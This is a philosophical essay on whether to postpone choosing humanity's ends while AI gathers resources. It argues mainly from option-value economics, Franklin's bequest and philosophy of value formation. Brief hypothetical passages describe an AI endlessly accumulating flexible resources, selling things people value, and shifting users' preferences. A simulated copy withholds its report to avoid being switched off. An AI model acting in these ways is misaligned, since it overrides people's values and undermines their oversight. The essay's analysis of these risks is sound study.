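One reply from people who expect technology to improve enormously is that lives will be much longer. If medicine gave a woman's father another two hundred healthy years, she could postpone time with him almost as easily as a game of chess. But the treatment has to arrive before he dies, and it doesn't lengthen every stage of life. Someone who lives to be a thousand may still be six for only one year, and parents who miss that year can't make it up later.

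Christiano mentions a more extreme possibility, putting people in cold storage as a last resort to keep them safe and reviving them later. He thinks this is workable, though almost certainly unnecessary.

If cold storage worked perfectly, it would stop the child growing up, which longer lives don't do. Her whole family could go into storage and have breakfast together a century later, when she would still be six. They would want her grandparents and friends to come too, and perhaps her school. Outside, the glacier would go on melting and AI systems would go on proving theorems. The family might also have wanted to live in their own century. Storage could get people through a dangerous period, but they couldn't think about what the future is for until they came out. If everyone went in, nobody would be using the waiting time to deliberate, as the plan intends.

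Re-creation works well for some goods. After fire destroyed Venice's opera house, La Fenice, in 1996, the city rebuilt it in its old style on the same site, and audiences returned in 2003. With enough energy and skill, engineers might one day fill a valley with ice in the shape of its former glacier. Villagers who missed the view could then see it again, but they would still have gone without it in the meantime.

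Climate scientists would be less satisfied with a re-created glacier. They work out what the atmosphere was once like from air bubbles in old ice, which date from around the time the snow fell. Once the ice has melted, nobody can put the right air back, because the bubbles were the record of what it was. Re-creating something takes information as well as resources, and later wealth can't buy information that no longer exists. But keeping the information often costs little. Researchers already drill ice cores from shrinking glaciers and store them in freezers, which makes part of a time-bound good storable.

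The same precaution works less well for people. An AI might learn from a man's letters and recordings to talk very much as he did. His daughter could find that comforting, and the AI might even give her the advice he would have given. But she couldn't spend time with him, because the AI would only be a very good record of him.

Suppose engineers copied the glacier down to the last bubble. The copy and the original would be the same end state, so a villager who still wanted the original would have a value that depends on history, even though she values a thing rather than an act. The glacier belongs with the outcome-based goods in the table only for people who would accept a perfect copy but can't get one.

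### More later instead of this one now

Someone who favours waiting can admit that a later instance of a good often doesn't replace the earlier one, and reply that enough later instances will make up for the loss. If a town gives up this summer's festival and can then afford three extra ones in later years, it has more festivals overall, and on this view it doesn't matter that none of them is this summer's. The question then becomes how much of a good people can get later by giving some up now, rather than whether they can keep it for later.

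G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing Conservatism* (published posthumously in 2011) argues that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Suppose a museum could destroy a fine painting in exchange for a slightly finer one. If paintings matter only for the amount of value they contain, the museum should agree. Cohen thought this misunderstands what it is to value a painting, because people who value a painting want that particular painting to go on existing.

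He also discussed things that matter to one person because of their place in that person's life. His example was an eraser he had used for decades. He didn't want to replace it with a new one, and he didn't think anyone else had reason to care about it.

People's attachments depend on chance, which is an obvious objection to Cohen's preference for what exists. If the museum had acquired the finer painting first, its visitors would now be defending that one. But this doesn't show that people should give up their attachments for a small gain. Parents would have loved a different child if they had had one, and that gives them no reason to swap the child they have.

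Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could justify losing something valuable, so his argument doesn't support keeping a painting if giving it up would bring a cure for malaria. It also concerns things that already exist, such as the glacier or the bond between a daughter and her father. It applies much less to other time-bound goods, such as next summer's festival or a proof that nobody has found. Yates compares the end of the Riemann hypothesis as an open problem to waking up and finding a familiar mountain gone from the view. Mathematicians had certainly grown attached to the problem, but preserving it would have meant keeping everyone ignorant of whether the hypothesis was true, and that ignorance is probably not the sort of valuable thing Cohen wanted to conserve.

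Where Cohen's argument applies, it affects how an AI should gather resources. Flexible influence is useful because its owner can turn it into almost anything else, so an AI that wants more of it has a reason to exchange particular things for more flexible resources, such as money. It could sell an old wood for timber and invest the money, and its users could later afford a bigger wood. For someone who values the old wood as Cohen valued existing things, selling it is a loss that the bigger wood doesn't undo. She could avoid this by telling the AI beforehand which things it must not sell, but she would then be choosing some of her ends before the AI began gathering resources.

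## What waiting costs and when it should end

A woman who tells her AI never to sell an old woodland gives up some flexibility. How much she gives up depends on what she might learn later and what she could do with that knowledge. Since the 1970s, economists have developed methods for calculating the value of keeping a choice open, mostly for decisions about land and factories. These methods can also show when someone has kept a choice open too long.

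### The value of choosing later

Suppose officials have to decide whether a developer may build on a stretch of wilderness, and they don't know how much people will care about it in thirty years. If they preserve it and hardly anyone turns out to care, they can still build, but once they build, they can't bring the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that officials who expect to learn more should count an extra benefit to preservation, even if they don't mind risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

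This benefit is a form of option value. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value because they already used "option value" for a benefit that comes from disliking risk. The OECD describes it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when people are uncertain, can't undo their choice, and may learn more by waiting.

In 1979 the economist David Kreps studied flexibility by considering someone who picks a menu now and a dish from it later. He assumed that extra dishes never make a menu worse for her, and that if adding fish to a menu gains her nothing, it still gains her nothing after other dishes have been added. Kreps proved that such a person ranks menus as if she had a list of moods she might be in later and scored each menu by adding up how much she would value its best dish in each mood.

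For example, she may have one mood in which fish is worth 10 to her and steak 4, and another in which the values are reversed. Summed across both moods, a menu with only fish or only steak scores 14, but a menu with both scores 20. She will pay for the longer menu even though she is indifferent between the two short ones. The theorem doesn't require her to be able to describe her moods, so it suits people who can't yet say what they might come to want.

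The theorem favours waiting only if the later menu contains everything on the earlier one. A hotel guest who stays in bed until noon to keep his options open misses breakfast. Because his noon menu lacks something the morning menu had, Kreps's conditions don't determine which menu is better.

### Two sisters and their mother

Two sisters have inherited some land. They could build a school on it or turn it into a bird sanctuary. One of these ends is right and worth 100, and the other is worth nothing. The sisters think each is equally likely to be right, and in ten years they will know which is. They can't undo either choice.

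If the sisters choose now, the expected value of their choice is 50. Their mother, who won't live another ten years, could also work on the project with them. Let p be the value of working with her. Choosing now then yields 50 + p. Waiting yields 100, because the chance to learn adds 50, so waiting is better only if p is below 50.

But perhaps the sisters mainly want time with their mother, and would be as happy gardening with her as building a school. Then they can have p while they wait, so waiting yields 100 + p, which beats 50 + p however large p is. Much of the appeal of the decide-later plan comes from cases like this one, where people can do things they value now, such as having breakfast with their children, before deciding what to do with distant galaxies.

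In the same example, waiting has option value only if the sisters don't know which end is right, can't switch ends at no cost, and will learn something during the ten years. If any one of these conditions failed, waiting would lose them p and gain them nothing. If they already knew which end was right, they would get 100 + p by starting now and only 100 by waiting. If they could turn a school into a sanctuary at no cost, they could start on either, switch in ten years if necessary, and again get 100 + p. If the ten years would teach them nothing, they would get 50 + p by starting now and 50 by waiting.

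Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985) calls this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. The assumption fits the sisters only if they can learn what they need to know from ten years of reading and conversation. If they could learn it only by running a school or a sanctuary, waiting ten years would not help them choose.

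In the wilderness case, caution favours waiting because building is permanent and waiting isn't. For the sisters, deciding to wait is permanent too, at least as far as their mother is concerned. Anyone who cites irreversibility as a reason to postpone choosing ends should give equal weight to what postponing makes impossible.

They could instead build a small school on a tenth of the land and keep the rest until they know more. Suppose the value they get is proportional to the land they use well. The tenth then has an expected value of 5 and the rest is worth 90, so they get 95 + p if their mother enjoys the small project as much as a large one. This is better than waiting whenever p is above 5, and always better than committing everything now. Many time-bound goods likewise take few resources. For example, a month off work to be with a dying parent takes up very little of the resources humanity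 might one day use.

Waiting is worth 100 only if the sisters are certain to choose correctly in the end. If they have only an 80% chance, waiting is worth 80 and is better only if p is below 30. Christiano's guesses about the losses from failures of deliberation add up to about a fifth of the future's potential value, which would put waiting at roughly 80. Dai's guess of more than half would put it below 50, so the sisters would do better to toss a coin today even if p were zero. Neither guess settles whether to wait, because both are about the whole future and bad reasoning would probably spoil an early choice as well. But the benefit of waiting clearly depends on how well people will use the time.

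### Shares that pay no dividend

Financial economists have studied a very similar problem. An American call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, at any time up to an expiry date. Robert Merton proved in *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) that if the share pays no dividend, the holder should never exercise the option before the expiry date, even if the share price has risen well above the strike price.

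Suppose the share costs 120, the strike price is 100, the option has a year left and the bank pays 4% interest. If the holder exercises now, she makes 20. She could instead keep the option and put about 96 in the bank, which will grow to 100 by the end of the year. If the share is then above 100, she uses the money to buy it, and if it is below 100, she keeps the money. Either way she has at least as much as someone who owned the share all year. So the option and the 96 together must be worth at least 120 today, which makes the option alone worth at least about 24. If she exercised it now, she would lose at least about 4.

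The Imperial College London lecture notes *More on European Options* (2014) give the same proof in general form and explain it with two reasons to wait. The holder earns interest on the strike price until she pays it. She is also insured against a collapse in the share price, because she can let the option lapse, while a shareholder would bear the loss. People who postpone choosing their ends have similar advantages, because their resources keep growing and they aren't stuck with an end that turns out to be a mistake.

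Only the second advantage depends on learning. A firm can gain from postponing a payment even if it knows everything about the project, but the officials in the wilderness case gain only from what they find out. This difference was part of what made it hard for Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, to compare the option value in his paper with Arrow to the one in newer work on investment.

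Dividends change the advice because they go to shareholders, not option holders. Suppose each share is worth 120 and the company is about to pay a dividend of 30, after which the share price will fall to 90. An option holder who exercises today pays 100 for a share worth 120. If she waits, she will only have the right to pay 100 for a share worth 90.

Time-bound goods are like dividends. The sisters can work on a project with their mother only if they have one, just as an investor gets this year's dividend only if she owns the share. For people whose values include no such goods, the argument for waiting is as strong as Merton's theorem, and they should keep their resources flexible until something forces them to choose. Other people have to compare the time-bound goods they would miss with what they gain by waiting.

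### How good an end has to look

The decide-later plan has no deadline to force a decision, so it is more like an option that lasts for ever than an ordinary option, which expires. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to use an option that lasts for ever. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park. Its costs include the digging and the recreation that visitors would lose, and no one could repair the ecology afterwards. McDonald and Siegel show that the government should wait until the benefits exceed the costs by a margin, rather than build as soon as they exceed them at all.

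Let V be the value today of the project's future benefits, and I the cost of committing to it. V changes over time in a partly random way. If the government plans to build when V first reaches some level C, it will gain C − I at that point. The value of this plan today is

(C − I) × (V/C)^b

where the second factor allows for the delay and for the chance that V never gets that high. The number b is above 1, and a larger b means a heavier discount for waiting. Suppose V and I are both 1 and b is 2. A plan to build at C = 1.5 is worth about 0.22, a plan to build at C = 2 is worth 0.25, and a plan to build at C = 3 is worth 0.22 again, because the larger gain comes too late or not at all. The best level is 2. So a project that would gain nothing today is worth a quarter of its cost to someone who can choose when to start it.

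In general, the best level V\* is given by

V\*/I = b/(b − 1)

with

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √(((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²).

The yearly interest rate is r, and s is the volatility of V, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The payout rate d is the yearly benefit, as a fraction of V, that people get only if they have already committed. For a share, this is the dividend. For an end people might choose, it includes the time-bound goods that come only from living by that end. The table shows the results for r = 4% and s = 20%.

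| Payout rate d | b | V\*/I |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 1.19 | 6.4 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | no limit |

If the time-bound goods are worth 8% of the end's value each year, people should commit once the end looks 1.4 times as valuable as what they would give up for it. If the goods are worth only 1%, people should wait until the end looks 6.4 times as valuable. Reaching that higher threshold takes about 185 years on average if the two values start equal and people are neutral about risk.

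As d approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit. A plan that assumes nothing is lost by waiting therefore has no date for deciding, because it is always better to wait a little longer, however good an end looks. An investor who follows this advice can still sell the option whenever she needs money. Humanity has no one to sell its option to, so if it followed the advice, it would hold an increasingly valuable right to choose and never use it.

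Greater uncertainty also raises the required ratio. With d at 4%, the ratio is 1.4 when volatility is 10%, 2 at 20% and 3.7 at 40%. This fits the usual advice that people who are very unsure of their values should be slow to commit.

The required ratio falls if the opportunity might vanish. McDonald and Siegel consider an innovator who is waiting to launch a product when a rival brings out a better one, making the first worthless. In their model, a yearly chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With d at 1%, a 3% chance each year that the opportunity disappears lowers the required ratio from 6.4 to about 2.6. A mathematician who hopes to be first to prove a theorem faces much the same risk, as does someone who keeps putting off a visit to an elderly aunt, who may die before it happens.

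Some opportunities end on a known date instead, as a child's sixth year does. McDonald and Siegel's formula doesn't cover these, but they point out that the required margin disappears on the last possible day. Someone who still has the choice then should commit if the benefits exceed the cost at all.

### Wine, wills and gift certificates

In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a bottle of EverBetter Wine, "which continues to get better forever", and asked when its owner should drink it. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the puzzle. An ordinary wine improves for some years and then goes off, so there is a best day to drink it. With EverBetter Wine, whatever day the owner picks, the next would have been better. If he lives forever and always waits for a better day, he never drinks it, which is worse than opening it on any day.

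The owner can avoid waiting forever if he stops looking for the best day to open the wine. Suppose that after n years the wine is worth 100n/(n + 1), so it is worth 50 after one year, 90 after nine and 99 after ninety-nine. Its value never reaches 100, so if he opens it after nine years, he knows that waiting longer would have gained him less than 10. People who expect their understanding of ethics to keep improving could set a date for the same reason, even if they don't believe they will have finished by then. If the wine's value could grow without limit, the owner couldn't limit how much he gives up by opening it, but opening it on any date would still be better than never opening it.

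Benjamin Franklin set dates in advance for spending the money he left to Boston and Philadelphia. In a 1789 codicil to his will, he gave each city £1,000 to lend to young craftsmen at 5% interest. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, borrowers in Boston had to be "young married artificers" under twenty-five, and the town's selectmen managed the fund with the ministers of its oldest churches. Franklin calculated that £1,000 would become £131,000 in a century. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another hundred years, when he expected the fund to exceed £4 million.

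Franklin died in April 1790, and the second century of his bequest ended in 1990. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reported about $4.5 million in Boston and about $520,000 in Philadelphia. Stewart, in *The Philadelphia Bequest*, puts the Philadelphia sum at $2 million. The smaller figure may be only the city's share, because Franklin left about three-quarters of the final sum to the state.

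Boston's fund fell nearly 33% short of Franklin's target and Philadelphia's almost 70%, according to BenefitsPRO's *The Tale of Two Trusts* (2017). Those percentages seem to be based on converting his target from pounds to dollars at the 1990 rate. At the rate of his own day, the shortfalls would be much larger. In the early 1950s Boston's fund was five times the size of Philadelphia's, but by the end it was only about twice as big. BenefitsPRO blames political interference, which affected Philadelphia's fund in the late nineteenth century and Boston's after the Second World War. A large sum with no immediate use tempts officials who can think of a use for it, and many such officials will hold office over two centuries.

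Franklin's design was otherwise a good one. The money was useful while it grew, because craftsmen could borrow it to set up in business. The dates also meant that somebody eventually had to decide how to spend it, even though two hundred years of waiting hadn't produced agreement on what it was for. In Philadelphia, Stewart writes, the suggestions included paying off government deficits, building low-income housing, giving the money to a university and funding scholarships for students learning a trade. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* describes the final payment as unrestricted, which made it flexible influence in Christiano's sense. The institute, a science museum that the first payment had helped to create, received $850,000 towards a building campaign that included an IMAX theatre.

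People also put off pleasures they could have at once. Shu and Gneezy (2010), in *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, studied this in five experiments. In one, people who received a café gift certificate were less likely to use it if it expired after two months than if it expired after three weeks, as Cubic-Sci's *Someday Never Comes* reports. Free cinema tickets with later expiry dates also went unused more often, and people who had more tickets put off using them more. In another comparison, visitors who spent two weeks in a city saw more of its sights on average than people who had lived there for a year.

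The comparison with residents is the weakest of these, because tourists have come to see the sights and residents may have come for a job. The certificates are a better test because both groups were offered the same treat and only the deadline differed. Anyone with a two-month certificate could have used it in the first three weeks, so by Kreps's reasoning it can't be worse than a three-week one. The recipients agreed. Postrel (2009), in *The Gift-Card Economy*, quotes Shu and Gneezy's finding that people with more time expect to be more likely to do the enjoyable thing, yet "are actually less likely to do so". They apparently expect to be less busy later.

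Later work by Shu and Marissa Sharif suggests that people also wait for an occasion good enough for what they have. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, they save a bottle of wine or a free concert pass for an imagined perfect moment. Keeping a bottle for a while may be sensible, since some wine improves with age. But waiting isn't sensible when people save chocolates until they are no longer nice to eat, or when someone skips several bands she likes and finally uses the pass on one she doesn't.

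The experiments give some reason to doubt that people with plenty of time and resources will notice when they have waited long enough. They could keep putting off the choice because no generation felt wise enough to make it, as people save a bottle for a perfect occasion. But the long-run future matters much more than a slice of cake, and people might take more care over a bigger decision. An AI could also remind them that a certificate was about to expire.

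### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

An investor can look up a share's price and dividend, and can infer from an option's price how much volatility other traders expect, but nobody quotes a price for time with a mother or for a people writing its own constitution. An AI that left out goods without a price would in effect set d to zero for them, and under the formula it would then never stop gathering resources. A rough guess at d is much safer than leaving it out, because the result changes far more between 0 and 1% than between 4% and 5%.

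The formula also assumes that volatility stays constant, which might be roughly true of a share. But people thinking about their values may learn a lot in the first twenty years and very little in the next two hundred. As they learn less, V changes less from year to year, and they have less reason to keep waiting. Someone who applied the early volatility throughout would wait too long.

The Imperial College London notes describe a manufacturer who needs copper and has bought options on it in case the price rises. After six months his stocks run low, and he exercises the options early so the factory can keep running. Merton's reasons for waiting don't apply to him, because he isn't worried that the price of copper will fall when he intends to use it rather than sell it, and he would rather make things with his money than earn interest on it.

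A trader could reply that the manufacturer should sell his options, which are worth more than he gets by exercising them, and buy copper at the market price. This is good advice when the options and the copper can both be traded. But a daughter can't sell her option to see her father later and use the money to buy an afternoon with him now. She is more like the manufacturer than the investor, because she wants the time with her father itself, and she can't get it anywhere else.

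The biggest difference is that the sisters' waiting can harm someone who never benefits from it. An investor who waits both loses the dividends and gets the benefit of waiting, so she can subtract one from the other. In the sisters' case, suppose p is 40 and consists entirely of their mother's pleasure in working with them. Waiting is better by 10 in total, but their mother loses 40 and dies before anyone gains. The sisters may still be right to wait, but they can't tell her, as an adviser could tell the investor, that she will be better off in the end.

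If the wait is long, the people who wait may be entirely different from the people who finally choose. People alive now could be too impatient, because most of the benefit of a better choice would go to people who don't exist yet. Their descendants could just as easily be too willing to wait, because they didn't have to live through the earlier years of waiting. AI systems could use some of their early earnings to compensate people who wait, for example by giving an elderly person better medical care and more free time, but they couldn't give her the particular good she missed.

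A woman of eighty and her granddaughter of twenty might therefore disagree about when to choose, even if they agree about everything else in the formula. If the grandmother puts the yearly value of what she would miss at 8% and the granddaughter puts hers at 1%, the grandmother will want to commit to an end that looks 1.4 times as good as what they would give up for it, while the granddaughter will want to wait for one that looks 6.4 times as good. The grandmother will almost certainly die before they find one that good.

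## Whether ends can be chosen later by people who have not lived by them

Someone who waits for an end that looks 6.4 times as good as what she would give up for it must be able to judge how good an end is. People may learn to do this mainly by living by an end, as the two sisters with the inherited land might have had to learn by running a school. If so, a long wait could make people much richer without making them better at choosing.

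Christiano's proposal to "ask the user later" works best if people's preferences already exist, or will emerge from thinking, and people lack only the means to satisfy them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research has no worked-out theory of human values and tacitly borrows one from economics, which narrows the range of values AI can serve. The economic theory is least helpful for values that people have not yet formed.

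### Learning to want something

The philosopher Agnes Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes valuing something from believing it to be valuable. She believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and her friends would be baffled if she went to Germany to hear it. The same trip would make sense for her mother, who values opera.

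People often change themselves to fit values they already have. Callard gave up being a vegetarian because her relatives in Hungary kept cooking meat for her, and she thought a good guest should enjoy what her hosts serve. She calls this self-cultivation, and a person who does it can see in advance what she will gain. In aspiration, by contrast, a person tries to acquire a value for its own sake before she properly grasps it. Callard's example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a class, listens to one piece every night before bed and subscribes to the symphony. He isn't trying to relax or to impress anyone. He could say he was doing it for the intrinsic value of music, but he would sound unconvincing because he can't yet appreciate that value.

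Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) calls reasons like Bill's "proleptic". Someone with a proleptic reason knows that their appreciation of something is defective and acts to improve it. Callard argues that nobody could work out such a reason from the person's present desires. An AI that knew the woman who started eating meat might have predicted the change, because it followed from her hospitality. If Callard is right about aspiration, the same AI could not derive a life of music from Bill's present values by reasoning alone.

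A sceptic can reply that Bill must have had some faint liking for music, or he would never have signed up, and that he is only extending it. Callard admits that a stubborn opponent can reinterpret any example this way. But the reply doesn't help the decide-later plan much, because even if Bill's love of music grows from a faint liking, it grows because he listens.

Callard's main evidence comes from college. A student who picks courses like a shopper would have to know already what she wants, which is part of what she came to learn. Her professors can't decide for her either, the way parents do for a small child. An AI treats its users like shoppers if it waits for their instructions, and like children if it works out their ends for them. Callard thinks adults instead need teachers who take a student's half-formed interest seriously and let her develop it herself.

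In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Elijah Millgram makes the more general claim that adults learn what matters by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised and then generalising, which he calls practical induction. He calls "I want it!" a childish reason. He went into philosophy to establish results that others could build on. He came to think that there are no such results, but that trying to get them, and dismantling other people's attempts, was enormously rewarding. He could hardly have chosen that end at the start, since he was wrong about what the activity was.

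Millgram thinks people depend on this kind of learning because their occupations keep changing. A migrating bird can do well with a fixed desire to fly south when winter comes. Evolution couldn't have equipped anyone with the goals of a chemist or a factory manager, so people who enter a new line of work have to discover what is worth caring about in it. His argument gives some support to waiting, because what people learn from today's occupations may be a poor guide to ends for a very different world. People would need to keep learning as the world changed.

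### Thirty years without music

Suppose Bill takes the advice to gather resources first. At thirty he skips the class and the symphony, works through his evenings and invests what he earns. At sixty he has several million dollars and asks himself what to do with the money. He could endow a chamber orchestra and spend his retirement listening to it, or buy a boat and sail round the world, but he has tried neither.

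String quartets bore Bill, as they did at thirty, so if an AI asks him now, he will probably say he wants the boat. His answer is sincere, but he never learned to listen to music. He may also have stopped wanting anything that takes up an evening. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists people's tendency to adapt what they want to constrained circumstances among the problems with using preferences as a guide to values. Bill's friends can't settle the matter either, because the musical ones tell him that music changed their lives and the sailors say the same about sailing.

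A man with millions can still take up music at sixty. The quartets will be available, so music is a storable good for him as long as he keeps his hearing. But he has to do the listening himself, even if he can pay for better teachers. If he needs five years to learn to appreciate a quartet and another five to become a sailor, he will be seventy before he can compare the two.

Simple arithmetic shows what he gave up. Suppose one use of the money he had at thirty would have been worth 100 to him and the other nothing, and only experience could tell him which. By sixty his money has doubled, so the right choice is worth 200, but he has to guess, so he can expect only 100. If he had spent a tenth of his money along the way on trying both and found out which was right, he would now have 180. Practice that costs a fraction c of his money and gives him a probability q of choosing correctly is better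 than guessing if (1 − c)q is more than 1/2. If it costs a tenth, it only has to raise his chance of being right from 50% to about 56%.

### What nobody can find out by babysitting

The arithmetic assumes that Bill knows how much the right choice would be worth. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people can't know even this about some of their most important choices, such as having a first child.

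Paul starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing it is like. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because the person learns something she could not have learned without having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Having a child is usually transformative in both ways.

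On the standard account of rational choice, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. A woman who wants to decide by what parenthood would be like for her can't assign those values. Cautious rules, such as picking the act whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help, because they need values too. When Paul wrote, many survey measures suggested that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with life than other people, though the findings were mixed. But a woman who had always longed for a child would find it bizarre to let those averages overrule her.

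Two replies in the same journal dispute Paul's central step. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that people can estimate the value of an epistemically transformative experience beforehand, and *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* also defends prospective parents who form expectations. This seems right for rough estimates. Mary doesn't know what red looks like, but she has good reason to expect seeing it to be less dreadful than losing a leg. Callard instead objects to the idea of a single leap from one set of preferences to another. She thinks people grow into motherhood through a process they can guide rationally as they go.

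If Paul is right, her argument counts against choosing without the experience at any age, so it doesn't give people a reason to choose their ends early. A woman who rules out children at twenty-five knows as little about having them as one who rules them out at forty. The argument also applies only to choices that people make by imagining what an outcome would be like for them. Someone can want future people to be free from torture without having been tortured. But many proposals for the distant future involve new kinds of minds and new ways of living, and those who choose between them will want to know what it is like to live such lives.

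### Practising while the money grows

Bill could have had both music and money. One piece a night takes perhaps twenty minutes, and he could have kept nearly all his savings. Millgram similarly recommends testing big goals by first trying the parts most likely to disappoint. A couple who dream of running a vineyard, for example, can spend one autumn picking someone else's grapes. If AI systems do the earning, people will have far more time for this than Bill had.

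Universities already offer this on a large scale. Callard moved from physics to classics as an undergraduate without feeling that she had started again, although her later switch from classics to philosophy meant leaving one doctoral programme for another. She lists the conditions that make changes like the first one easy. Students can study almost anything and can also try drama, politics, friendship and romance. Nobody expects them to be experts or to produce anything of value to others, and their teachers guide them without taking charge. People whose AI systems kept them safe and fed could live under such conditions for much longer than four years. Christiano's slow human deliberation, in which people go on living ordinary lives, leaves room for this.

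Small trials have limits, though. Paul thinks babysitting teaches people how to hold and change a baby, but not what it is like to raise a child of their own. Callard's teaching experience suggests another limit. Her students learn to read and argue well when they come to care about Descartes, and she doubts anyone wrote a great paper on him just to acquire skills for a later career. Someone who samples ten ways of life in ten months, always with the final choice in mind, may not get far enough into any of them to learn what it is worth.

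More powerful technology might allow better trials. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the philosophical writer Lukas Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser, where people can run simulated copies of themselves through other lives and read the copies' reports. Paul accepts that a perfect duplicate who had a child could tell her how to value the experience, but sets the idea aside as science fiction. Such duplicates might become possible under the decide-later plan. Gloor warns that the copies may not want to cooperate. A copy who has raised a child for ten years would have a very good reason to refuse to write her report if she would then be switched off.

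People who choose later may also be wiser. Gloor expects that, if things go well, they will have better science and philosophy and will see options nobody has thought of yet. He counts many past changes in moral attitudes as progress. But he also points out that Jeremy Bentham had argued for equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery by around the end of the eighteenth century, so people don't always have to wait to choose wisely.

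### The cost of deferring to a wiser self

A person's idealized values, in Gloor's sense, are what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. Deferring to them means giving less weight to what she cares about now and trying to act for that wiser self. He describes this as a strategy for getting something she wants, so it can be a good or a bad one. Clarifying her values is worthwhile only if the added clarity is more valuable than what she could otherwise do with the time.

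People who already have a moral conviction lose much more by stopping to reflect further than people who have no favourite view. Gloor compares moral views to mountains. If there is only one and fog hides it, everybody should wait for the fog to lift. But if there are several good mountains and a woman has already begun to climb one, she loses something real by going back to the valley to reconsider.

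The wiser self may also not have a single answer. Gloor thinks the result of reflection could depend on the order in which people encounter the arguments, the company they keep and how their advisers phrase things. If a woman would reach different values each time she reflected, her idealized values are under-defined, and waiting won't reveal which are really hers. At some point she has to commit to some values, and Gloor quotes Carlsmith's advice that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now".

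A peaceful retreat might even prevent some values from forming. Many people devote themselves to a cause because they have met someone who needed help and found that helping mattered to them. In Gloor's retreat, the outside world is paused and nobody is in need. He leaves open whether this makes for better or worse choices, but someone who reflected there for a century could easily not understand why anyone would give up a career to run a hospice. He also thinks some people defer because they have never practised forming convictions. They don't practise because they feel unready, so the feeling persists.

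### Preferences that form during the wait

AI systems will influence people while they wait to choose their ends, even if nobody intends it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people build their preferences partly through the tools, institutions and choices they encounter. After choosing between two options, for example, people tend to like the chosen one more, especially if their initial preference was weak. The paper therefore treats a person's preferences, like the state of the world, as something an AI's actions can change.

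One rule Kanwal and Tran propose is that a person should be able to endorse what happened from the standpoint of the preferences she ends up with. By itself, this rule would let an AI succeed by making her easy to please, so they also limit how far and how fast it may shift her preferences. When an AI is unsure what someone wants, they would have it protect her future options, including her capacity to form new beliefs and values, which a bank balance doesn't measure. Their proposal is a sketch, and they leave open how to measure any of these things.

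Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a simple mathematical model of the same process. Each person has an assistant with a picture of her values, which it updates as she changes. Her values drift towards that picture because she relies on the assistant, and towards whatever suits current conditions because she learns from experience. If conditions change steadily, and we ignore chance and differences between people, their equations imply that her values trail behind by

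(v/w) × (1 + α/λ).

Here v is how far conditions move each year, w is the fraction of the gap she closes each year by learning from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how fast it updates its picture of her. Suppose v is 1 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, she trails by 10 units. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, she trails by 30. If she then leads a more sheltered life and learns half as fast, she trails by 60. At the original rate of learning, an assistant that updated its picture fully every year (λ = 1) would leave her 12 units behind.

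These numbers illustrate assumptions and don't measure real people. The model also assumes that one set of values suits each set of conditions best, but Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that people ought to adopt those values. Still, the model shows how an assistant faithful to someone's old values could hold her back, and why it would then matter more that she keeps learning from life.

An AI that asks a person the same question twice may get different answers. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025) found that people's moral preferences shifted over time, apparently for different reasons, and that some shifts may reflect real changes in moral reasoning. An AI that sees only the answers can't easily tell whether the person learned something or changed their answer on a whim. It could judge this better if it also knew what the person had been doing between the two answers.

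### How much practice is enough

Practice needs few resources compared with what the plan hopes to gather, but it takes years of people's lives, and AI can't do it for them. People have to practise during the wait, because if they start only when it ends, they will be in Bill's position at sixty.

No one needs to have tried every end, but for each end under serious consideration, some of the people choosing should have lived by it, or by its nearest available equivalent, long enough to find out whether it is disappointing. They need a say in the choice because their reports can't fully convey what they learned. When a society chooses what its resources are for, the people choosing should therefore include parents and people without children, believers and unbelievers, and people who have worked at something difficult for decades.

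Some of the practice has to involve decisions with real consequences. People who have only played at governing, while an AI made every decision that mattered, won't know what it is like to be responsible for a bad one. Before they decide together what to do with most of the universe's resources, they should have run towns and countries, made mistakes and had to fix them. This limits how much of the work people following the plan can hand over to AI, even if they care only about making a good choice in the end.

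No one can practise beforehand for some ends, such as living with a radically altered mind. People could first commit a small part of their resources to such an end and let volunteers live by it for a generation, just as the sisters could first build a small school on a tenth of their land. The volunteers' reports would be useful but hard to interpret, because people who have lived one way for thirty years have often come to like it.

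## How much people value choosing and doing for themselves

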